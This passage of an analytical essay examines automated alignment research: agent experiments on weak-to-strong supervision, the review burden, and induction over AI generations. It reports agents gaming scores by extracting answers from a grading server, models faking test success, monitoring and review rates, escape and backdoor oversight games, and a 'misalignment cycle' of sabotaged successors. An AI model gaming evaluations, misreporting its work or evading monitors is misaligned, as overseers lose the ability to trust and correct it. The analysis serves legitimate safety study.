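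The most important test for the plan is whether a method works on a real product. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods, which had recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of reading the model's preferences, and they tried only one method. Still, the agents had developed their ideas on models with half a billion and four billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and they tended to exploit features of those particular models and data. If researchers have to rework each discovery before it helps with a frontier model, the whole job will take longer than the five days.

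The agents also cheated, although the researchers had tried hard to prevent it. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks and disqualified the entries that used them, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

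People still made one important contribution by starting each agent in a different, vaguely described direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. This is the problem Trammell describes, since the nine agents were copies of one model and therefore not independent of each other. In his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) called choosing directions the only meaningful role left for people in this research, and asked when AI could take that over too.

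### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the August experiment, which partly answered Clark's question. For each of ten known ways in which models misbehave, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores and tried again.

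Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score combined them so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report how far the best method for each failure moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one.

| Failure | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
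|---|---|
| Cheating on the stated goal (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Inventing facts | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the behaviour. This is better evidence of real progress than a high score on the original benchmarks would be.

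For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. The researchers therefore do not treat the result as a direct contest. They see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the promising methods that agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips it used for training, while the people earned $150 an hour.

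In a further test, agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had helped in April. One likely reason is that the August agents began by reading the published research on each failure, so they already had plenty of human ideas. The agents could choose how to pursue the goal, but people had already defined it in measurable terms.

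There is also a little evidence on whether agents combine their efforts better than Soares's visionaries do. Agents working on sycophancy achieved a 23 per cent improvement when they could read one another's results and 17 per cent when they could not. Sharing results therefore seems to help, though the comparison rests on one run with sharing and one without.

Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The headline results do not include these drops. The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that this check would have missed any drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

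Cheating was rarer than the April results might suggest. A monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the winning methods depended on cheating. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The August experiment included a small version of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early, only partly aligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 came that close using about 2,400 training examples. But the score covers only the ten failures, so it is weak evidence of whether the rest of the model's behaviour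 was as good.

### Work without a ready-made score

Both experiments are what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, in which the main question is whether some exact measurement improved. For problems like these, the reply to the objection from speed is already convincing. Within days, agents got better results than people had in at least as much time, and a company could run thousands of these agents. Even a three-month window would leave time for a huge amount of such work.

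Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for the April experiment and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Neither experiment required an agent to decide which failures matter, or to find one that nobody had described. The August researchers point out that some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. For those failures, additional agents would have no score to improve.

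Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision itself will get around this. If agents found a method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train AI to judge work that has no score, such as the design of a research project, and could then automate that work too. This would require a method that transfers far more reliably than the ones from April did.

In the meantime, Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests, and people still do much of that design work. In August, researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. Suppose preparing sound tests for a new failure takes a team a month, and agents then need two days to find the best method. In three months the team would deal with three failures and the agents would be busy for six days, so making the agents ten times as fast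 would save less than a week.

Some failures will also take a long time to observe. The August agents trained and tested small models so quickly that they made about 150 attempts at each failure in two days. But some problems may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and only in some of its runs. The researchers therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In three months, an agent could run more than 4,000 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 30 if each took three days.

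## How long it takes to check research done by AI

If 3,000 agents did 3,300 researcher-years of alignment work in three months, people would still have to work out which results were right before relying on them, and they would read no faster than they do now. The stable period may therefore have to last as long as the checking takes, which could be much longer than the research itself.

### Why checking should be easier than doing

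Some results take almost no human time to check. In 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could verify the solution.

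Leike calls tasks like this "crisp", meaning they have clear success criteria and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues published in May 2026, is mainly about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's alignment.

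Work that looks clear-cut can also depend on fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that searches another model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the transcript and what to report.

Leike is optimistic mainly because he thinks evaluating research is easier than doing it. He told Filan that this holds for alignment research too, although evaluating it isn't easy. A reader can recognise a good idea backed by good experiments even if they couldn't have come up with it. AI can also help with the evaluation. People often overlook bugs in code, but they can usually confirm one that an AI critic points out. With the critic's help, they can then supervise harder tasks than they could alone, including training a better critic.

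Anthropic's April experiment supports him, at least for a problem where results can be scored. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to think of such ideas themselves. They found a few of the methods alien but could follow all of them. They expect agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if training rewards only results.

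Without a score, reviewers may not agree on what they are looking for. When Filan pointed out that there is little consensus on what good alignment research is, Leike took this as evidence that the problem is hard and the field is immature. Carlsmith adds that people who review a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have good reason to think this about an AI, so the same paper could need more checking if an AI wrote it.

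### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could mislead developers even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about research that looks convincing and survives extensive review but is wrong. They set aside the possibility that the research fails to find a solution, because developers would then know that they had failed.

Their argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to estimate the probability that a successor is scheming before developers deploy it. The estimate has to be both low and calibrated, meaning that when developers put such a risk at 1 per cent, they are wrong about one time in a hundred.

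Developers can't make this estimate by direct observation, since they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and probes of models' internals. Somebody then has to judge how much each measure reveals about the successor.

The next step is to combine the evidence, which is hard because studies often share assumptions. Suppose developers start out thinking that the successor is as likely to be scheming as not, and they run ten studies. An honest successor would certainly pass all ten. If *s* is the chance that a scheming one would pass all ten, then after ten passes

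probability of scheming = *s* ÷ (1 + *s*).

If a schemer has an even chance of passing each of the ten studies, independently of the others, *s* is 1 in 1,024 and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But the studies might all rely on the same theory of how training shapes behaviour. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and a schemer would then pass every study, *s* is about 0.101 and the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent. Ten more studies based on the same theory would leave it at about 9 per cent. Adding one study that did not depend on the theory, and that a schemer had an even chance of passing, would reduce it to about 5 per cent.

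The overall verdict can be badly overconfident even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake, because the studies share assumptions. Developers would know about some of these, such as two studies using the same technique, but not about others. The links between studies can also change suddenly. If a successor AI learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

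Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot:

- Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
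- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that it becomes difficult to trace how one study depends on another.
- A solution for superintelligence might rest on arguments that no person can follow.

Current models provide some evidence that errors are common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger, harder tasks. Models can do all of this without having a hidden plan.

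But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. So there is better evidence on how often AI makes errors than on whether reviewers would miss them. The worry about arguments nobody can follow also applies much less to a roughly human-level AI researcher. As Carlsmith says, people should find it substantially easier to evaluate work at the level of top human experts than superhuman work.

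Scientists usually deal with errors by correcting them later. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction may not be possible in alignment, because if developers wrongly conclude that a successor AI is safe and deploy it, it might stop them from correcting the mistake.

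This part of the argument is strongest when AI is near the upper end of the roughly human-level range. If a successor were misaligned but still too weak to overpower its safeguards, developers could learn from the mistake without a catastrophe, but they would need time to notice it, find the cause and recheck whatever else depended on it. Eighteen years passed between Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory, which explained their results. Even if AI worked twenty times as fast, a correction like that would take almost eleven months.

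### Training AI to judge better

More human feedback would not solve the problem, because people's approval is unreliable on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two other ways to train an AI to do them well.

One way to train an AI for research that people can't score is to train it on related tasks that they can score, and rely on the skill carrying over. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but can't judge those experiments themselves. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI will only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't measure how well the skill has carried over unless they can judge the experiments the AI designs.

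Carlsmith suggests a partial solution to this. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. That gives some evidence about how well it would do on level 3, provided the AI isn't deliberately misleading them.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Evaluating the process could save a great deal of time. If people had to read every paper, checking would take longer as AI agents produced more, but if they could establish that the agents reliably do good research, they could rely on a thousand papers almost as quickly as on ten. Establishing that requires a theory of how training carries over to new situations, which Pachocki says researchers still lack.

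The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone, often by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. In the kind of debate Google DeepMind proposes, for example, the human judge might have to settle only the point the dispute depends on. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. A judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the successor is scheming, and experts could easily disagree about that.

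The answers must then be combined. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods are not designed for this, because they assume the answers combine simply, like the steps of a deduction. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies.

Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Leike had seen a small version of this problem in preliminary experiments, where people who couldn't program tried to find faults in code with an AI's help and didn't know what to ask. Breaking up a judgement still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

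Developers can work on either approach before AI reaches human level. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, and on finished research projects that are too recent for the model to have seen. Any of this work left unfinished when the window begins will use up part of it.

Commercial pressure may help produce better ways to evaluate AI's work, since companies also want AI to do biology or plan business strategy, and those tasks are hard to evaluate too. But if companies automate capability research first, as Carlsmith fears, these methods might come too late.

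### Measuring, filtering and replicating

The first workaround Leike suggests for fuzzy tasks in *Alignment is not solved* is to make progress measurable. Researchers can measure the performance gap recovered, run automated audits, or score safeguards by how well they withstand automated attacks. In other areas, Leike thinks researchers could write detailed marking criteria, let agents optimise for them, and revise the criteria until they were hard to cheat.

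He would make up for agents' poor research taste by having them try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the best. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents running very cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

Repeating a test is a good way to deal with some kinds of error. If a worthless method has a 1 in 20 chance of looking successful by luck, its chance of doing so in all three of three independent repetitions is 1 in 8,000. But if a flaw in the test makes the method look successful, it will look successful every time the test is repeated.

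One reader replied to Leike that correlated errors are a more serious obstacle than a lack of taste. The reader argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. A field staffed by copies of one model, or by a few closely related models, would lose much of that protection.

The reader also doubted that developers could find all the fuzzy judgements in order to check them. An agent that writes a program makes dozens of such judgements, including how to organise the code, which results to plot and which patterns to mention. People don't have time to double-check them all. The reader expected errors to become more common as AI moved beyond work for which good human examples exist.

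Leike says that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of research time in his field. That is a good reason to expect automation to save a lot of labour, but a ten-minute decision can determine whether the next month's work is useful. His methods also seem better suited to finding promising techniques than to deciding whether a successor is safe. An agent can repeat an experiment hundreds of times, but every run relies on the same assumptions about how the experiment relates to the successor's behaviour.

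### What people have time to read

If people check the research themselves,

checking time = research produced × share of that effort needed to check it ÷ number of reviewers.

If checking the research takes 5 per cent of the effort human researchers would have needed to do it, the 3,300 researcher-years of work would need 165 reviewer-years of checking. That would take 100 full-time reviewers about 20 months. Even if they began on the first day, they would have finished less than a sixth of the checking when the agents stopped after three months.

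The 5 per cent share is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Wen and colleagues report spending "far less time" on checking but give no figure, and their problem was unusually easy to check.

| Checking effort as a share of research effort | Reviewer-years needed | Time for 100 reviewers | Reviewers needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 33 | 4 months | 132 |
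| 5 per cent | 165 | 20 months | 660 |
| 20 per cent | 660 | 6.6 years | 2,640 |

Finding 660 qualified reviewers would be difficult in a field that had perhaps 300 researchers in 2023. Agents working ten times as fast would produce 33,000 researcher-years of work in the same three months. If checking took 5 per cent as long as the research, 100 reviewers would need more than 16 years to check it all.

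People wouldn't need to check everything, because much of the work would be failed attempts. If the case for trusting the successor depended on only a tenth of the research, 100 reviewers could check that part in about two months. But someone would have to choose that tenth, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent selects the key papers, people are trusting its judgement about which ones matter.

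One more ambitious proposal for reducing the reading is to have an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the studies had captured. This would be a useful test, but an error that ran through the original research could also pass into the new studies.

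Random checks would find common errors quickly. If 1 per cent of results were flawed, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If the whole case depended on one flawed result and nobody knew which, reviewers who checked a tenth of the results would miss it nine times out of ten.

Agents may also have to wait for people to approve one stage of a project before starting the next. If a project has four stages and the review after each takes a month, the work takes at least four months, even if the agents finish their part in a day.

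People already review directly very little of what AI agents do inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for possible safety problems, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions.

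These figures concern monitoring for dangerous behaviour. They don't show how carefully people check the quality of research, and a researcher can evaluate a result without reading every transcript behind it. But they show how far companies already rely on AI to decide what human reviewers see, and suggest how easily a small group of reviewers could fall behind. At 50 flags a week, reviewing an incident that produced 5,000 would take about two years, although people would presumably work faster in an emergency.

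It is also unclear how many problems the human reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this at either company. They suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Airport security in the United States does something similar by displaying images of weapons on luggage inspectors' screens.

### When AI does the checking

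AI reviewers could remove most of the delay. If they sent only 1 per cent of the research to people, and checking still took 5 per cent of the effort, 100 people could finish in less than a week. The safety of the successor would then depend largely on whether the AI reviewers had chosen the right 1 per cent.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they are copies of one model. Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of serious errors. If three reviewers make mistakes independently, fewer than 1 per cent of these errors get past all of them. But if half of the errors that one copy misses are missed by every copy, at least 10 per cent get through however many copies developers use. Models from different companies might share fewer blind spots, though they are trained on much of the same human writing.

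AI reviewers might also learn to write criticism that merely sounds convincing. When Filan raised this worry, Leike called it one of the key things researchers need to figure out about scalable oversight. He suggested measuring it by planting a subtle flaw in a copy of a sound piece of work, showing people either the original or the flawed copy, and checking whether an AI critic helps them spot the flaw.

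Researchers can also compare what a model is able to detect with what it reports:

discriminator–critique gap = accuracy at telling flawed work from sound work − accuracy of the flaws reported in written criticism.

The first number comes from training a copy of the model to pick out the flawed version. A large gap would mean that the model can detect many problems it doesn't mention when asked for criticism.

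This test works best for detecting an AI reviewer that doesn't report errors it can recognise. It is less useful for the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a flaw the model can't recognise adds nothing to the gap. A reviewer could therefore have a gap of zero and still miss every serious error. Planted flaws help with this only if they resemble naturally occurring ones, and people may not know what those look like.

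If people keep the final decision, they will probably base it on summaries and recommendations from AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial at Anthropic in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. This suggests that human approval may add little independent checking, though it doesn't show that people would approve an unsafe successor.

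Developers can begin testing AI reviewers before the window opens, and testing need not take longer as the amount of research grows. But they would have to repeat the tests for each new model. If testing took a month and a better model arrived every two and a half months, as happened between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they would spend two fifths of each model's time at the frontier testing whether it reviewed reliably. They could avoid the delay by keeping an older model they had already tested, but then a weaker AI would be reviewing the work of a stronger one.

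## Whether each generation of AI can align the next

One reply to the objection from speed is that automated alignment doesn't need a long stable period. If each generation of AI can align a successor that is only slightly more capable, nobody has to finish the research while AI is near human level. The latest generation can work on each problem as it arises, while capability keeps rising.

Leike described the plan this way to Filan in 2023. He thought aligning superintelligence would take methods quite different from current ones, perhaps including a learning algorithm with mathematical guarantees, because people would want more confidence than tests alone can give. Some later generation of AI would do that work. He wanted the first AI researcher mostly finished three years into OpenAI's four-year project, which left about a year for all the generations after it.

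This reply resembles a mathematical induction. To prove something by induction, one shows that it is true of the first case and that it carries over from each case to the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* sets out the plan in nearly these terms:

1. Agent 0, the first AI researcher, is not scheming.
2. If Agent N is not scheming, it can help people establish that Agent N+1 is not scheming either, as long as Agent N+1 is only a little more capable.
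3. So no agent in the series is scheming, however capable the later ones become.

Each handover from one generation of AI to the next can fail, unlike a proven step in mathematics, which can be repeated indefinitely. Even if no generation schemes, the series can still break down, because an honest agent may be a poor researcher. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add that if a successor will itself do alignment research, developers must also estimate whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it.

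If people supervise every generation themselves, the capability gap between them and the AI grows each time. If each generation instead supervises the next, the gap between supervisor and supervised can stay the same, but people's trust in the tenth generation depends on ten handovers having gone well.

### Securing the first system

Besides testing the first AI researcher with methods kept out of its training, Leike suggested making two independent attempts to align it. Developers would train one model with AI-assisted human supervision and another on easy problems, relying on what it learned to carry over to hard ones. Each model could then check the other's answers, and a disagreement would show that at least one attempt had gone wrong.

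He thought it was hard to lie consistently, and that developers could find out how hard by training a model to do it. They would give the model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see how much help it needed to get past their tests.

Tests of this general kind had performed poorly by late 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". This does not imply that the production models were misaligned, and other methods, such as examining a model's internals, might do better. But a developer who relied on those evaluations would have little reason to trust Agent 0.

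Leike worried less about obviously misaligned systems than about systems whose alignment was uncertain. He imagined a company with a model that is probably fine, but a few experts still have doubts and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, look at more evidence, find it inconclusive and ask for another. Filan pointed out that delay could also harm safety if the model would otherwise be doing alignment research, and Leike agreed. A company that uses each generation of AI to align the next would face this decision at every handover.

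Agent 0 works at about the level of the best human researchers, so people can still follow its work, and safeguards may contain Agent 0 if the tests were wrong. Later generations will lack both advantages unless supervision and containment improve along with the AI.

### Keeping the gap small

Even if approximate continuity holds, a developer can take a large step by greatly increasing computing power. Small steps require more training runs and assessments than one big step, and a competitor may skip some of them.

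Even a small gain in capability can require new alignment research. If Agent N+1 has just learned to manipulate its own training, for example, Agent N's methods may no longer work. Bowkis and colleagues describe it only as a hope that each generation will be able to do the extra research needed to align the next.

The problem is worse if AI also changes the process that builds and selects its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that developers must then recheck any guarantees they had established for the old process. Theorists have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate, and have proved some results about idealised agents preserving their goals. According to the survey, how such requirements hold up when language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement is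 an open question. So developers of real systems have to rely on evidence about each handover.

### The odds over many handovers

If each handover fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

probability that all *n* handovers succeed = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten independent handovers each have a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is about 90 per cent. Leike told Filan that he gave some version of his plan an 85 per cent chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. If that took ten independent handovers, each would need about a 98.4 per cent chance of success.

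Handovers may not be independent, which could raise or lower the overall chance of success. If every failure came from the same flaw in the tests, the ten handovers would succeed or fail together, and the overall chance of success would stay near 95 per cent. But one failure could also make the next more likely, because an untrustworthy agent would then be helping to assess its successor. Developers might also repair some failures before the next handover. If each handover fails 5 per cent of the time and they repair half of these failures, the chance of getting through all ten rises from 60 to about 78 per cent.

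Smaller steps should make each handover safer, but they also mean more handovers. Suppose the chance of failure is proportional to the gap raised to some power *k*. If developers divide a fixed distance *D* into *n* equal steps, then, as long as the risks are small,

total risk ≈ *n* × *c* × (*D* ÷ *n*)ᵏ = *c* × *D*ᵏ × *n*¹⁻ᵏ,

where *c* is a constant. The total falls as *n* grows only if *k* is greater than 1, meaning that halving a gap more than halves its risk. If *k* equals 1, dividing the distance makes almost no difference, and if *k* is less than 1, it makes things worse. The table shows this for a distance that would carry a 20 per cent risk in a single jump, without the small-risk approximation.

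| Value of *k* | Risk of each of ten steps | Total risk in two steps | Total risk in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 26% | 48% |
| 0 (the size of the gap doesn't matter) | 20% | 36% | 89% |

Some causes of failure probably have little to do with the size of the gap. A reviewer can misread a result, or someone can steal or tamper with a model, however small the improvement. If each handover carries a fixed risk of 0.5 per cent on top of a risk that follows the first row of the table, the total risk is about 20 per cent in one jump, 6 per cent in six steps and 10 per cent in twenty. Beyond about six steps, extra handovers add more risk than the smaller gaps remove. The induction therefore works best with a moderate number of very reliable handovers.

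Assessing each successor also takes time. If each assessment takes two months, ten handovers take 20 months, which is about how long AI would take to cross the invented window of 40 to 2,000 hours at the pace of late 2026. Developers can train the next model while they assess the latest one, so capabilities can keep improving, but they can't rely on the latest model's judgement until they have finished assessing it. They therefore need a series of short stable periods instead of one long one, and during each the AI they already trust has to be good enough for the work at hand.

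These short periods become hard to fit in if progress accelerates. Suppose developers hand over to a new generation each time AI's time horizon doubles, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each takes 20 per cent less time than the last. The seventh doubling takes less than a month. If an assessment takes a month, from then on developers will still be assessing one generation when the next arrives. They could have AI do more of the assessment, skip generations and accept bigger gaps, or slow down.

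Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a way to express the effect of pace. They define a control half-life, the time after which the chance that people are still in control has fallen to a half:

half-life = time between handovers × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*).

Here *p* is the chance that a handover ends in permanent loss of control. If *p* is 5 per cent, the half-life is about 13.5 handovers. That is nearly three years with a handover every two and a half months, but little more than one year with a handover every month. To keep the half-life at nearly three years with monthly handovers, developers would have to cut the risk of each handover to about 2 per cent, and they would have less than half as much time to check each one.

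### Teaching a stronger student

Nobody has measured *k* for real handovers, but an early experiment by OpenAI's Superalignment team bears on it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models supervise larger ones, the set-up that Anthropic's agents later worked on. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A small model learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. The team then trained a larger model on those labels.

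The larger models almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students typically recovered about half of the performance gap. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. This task was the closest to actual alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. The researchers concluded that ordinary human supervision would be insufficient for superhuman models.

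They also tested the induction itself by passing supervision through two intermediate models before it reached the largest one. This helped substantially on chess puzzles, where students learned well from slightly weaker teachers and badly from much weaker ones. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. On those tasks, a much weaker teacher was not much worse than a slightly weaker one, so there was little to gain from adding intermediate models. In terms of the formula, *k* appeared to be above 1 for chess but not for the preference task.

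On the language tasks, rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when its teacher disagreed, worked far better than small steps. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors. Both findings are good news for alignment, but they give little support to the idea that the gap between teacher and student must be small.

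The students in the experiment had no hidden goals, so it tested whether they could learn from a poor teacher but not whether they would deceive one, which is what makes a handover dangerous. The researchers also warn that the tasks may have been artificially easy, since the models had already seen human-level work in their training data. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might be harder to draw out.

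Later theoretical work suggests that a chain depends heavily on its early members. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far a student's errors can fall, and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate and also well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident first generation would therefore be a bad teacher even if it were honest.

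More recent experiments have improved on the 2023 results, but none has yet tested a real handover from one generation to the next. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran in April 2026 closed nearly the whole gap on small models, but one of their leading methods made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The closest experiment to a real handover came in August, when Claude Sonnet 5 corrected much of the misbehaviour in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether the gains in its August experiments persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A successor would probably receive much of this training to make it more capable, and if the correction wore off in the process, the successor could not be relied on to align the next model.

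### Overseeing a stronger opponent

Engels and colleagues studied the harder case in which the stronger AI works against its overseer. They ranked models by general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They then had models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it, and fitted curves to show how each side's skill changed with general ability.

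In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model judges. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player secretly killing them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates what happens.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
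|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | The side hiding faults improves much faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escaping AIs barely do |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The figures also assume that the overseers have divided the gap into the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues calculated the figures from games between pairs of models and did not run a chain in which each winner went on to oversee the next model.

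Their theory explains when such a chain would help. Suppose both sides gain skill equally fast as general ability rises. The overseer's chance in each step then depends on the size of the step and on any advantage it has over an opponent of equal general ability. For a 400-point gap, their formula gives these chances of winning every step:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
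|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

An overseer with no advantage has at best an even chance against an opponent of its own level, so more steps only add chances to lose. With an advantage, two steps are better than one, but a bigger advantage helps much more. Splitting the gap into more steps helps more when the gap is wider. The researchers conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

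These games are simple, and the models played villains because they were prompted to. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. More capable models succeeded more often at hiding faults only because more of their faults worked. Real developers would also combine several methods, so 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that a real handover succeeds. But ten handovers need a success rate of about 99 per cent each, and oversight in the study's best game was about as good as guessing. The evidence that this kind of oversight would let a weaker AI control a stronger, hostile one is therefore poor, which makes it more important that no hostile AI enters the chain.

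### The misalignment cycle

When each generation of AI helps align the next, it can pass on its own misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" that starts when a company unknowingly lets a misaligned agent work on its successor. The agent could tamper with the training data or the model that scores answers during training. It could also sabotage the tests so that the company would trust the successor and give it the same job. Each misaligned generation would be more capable than the last. The cycle would also become harder to break as agents took over setting research priorities, because people might no longer know which goals the research was serving.

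A simple model shows what the cycle requires:

flaws in the successor = *r* × flaws in the present generation + new flaws,

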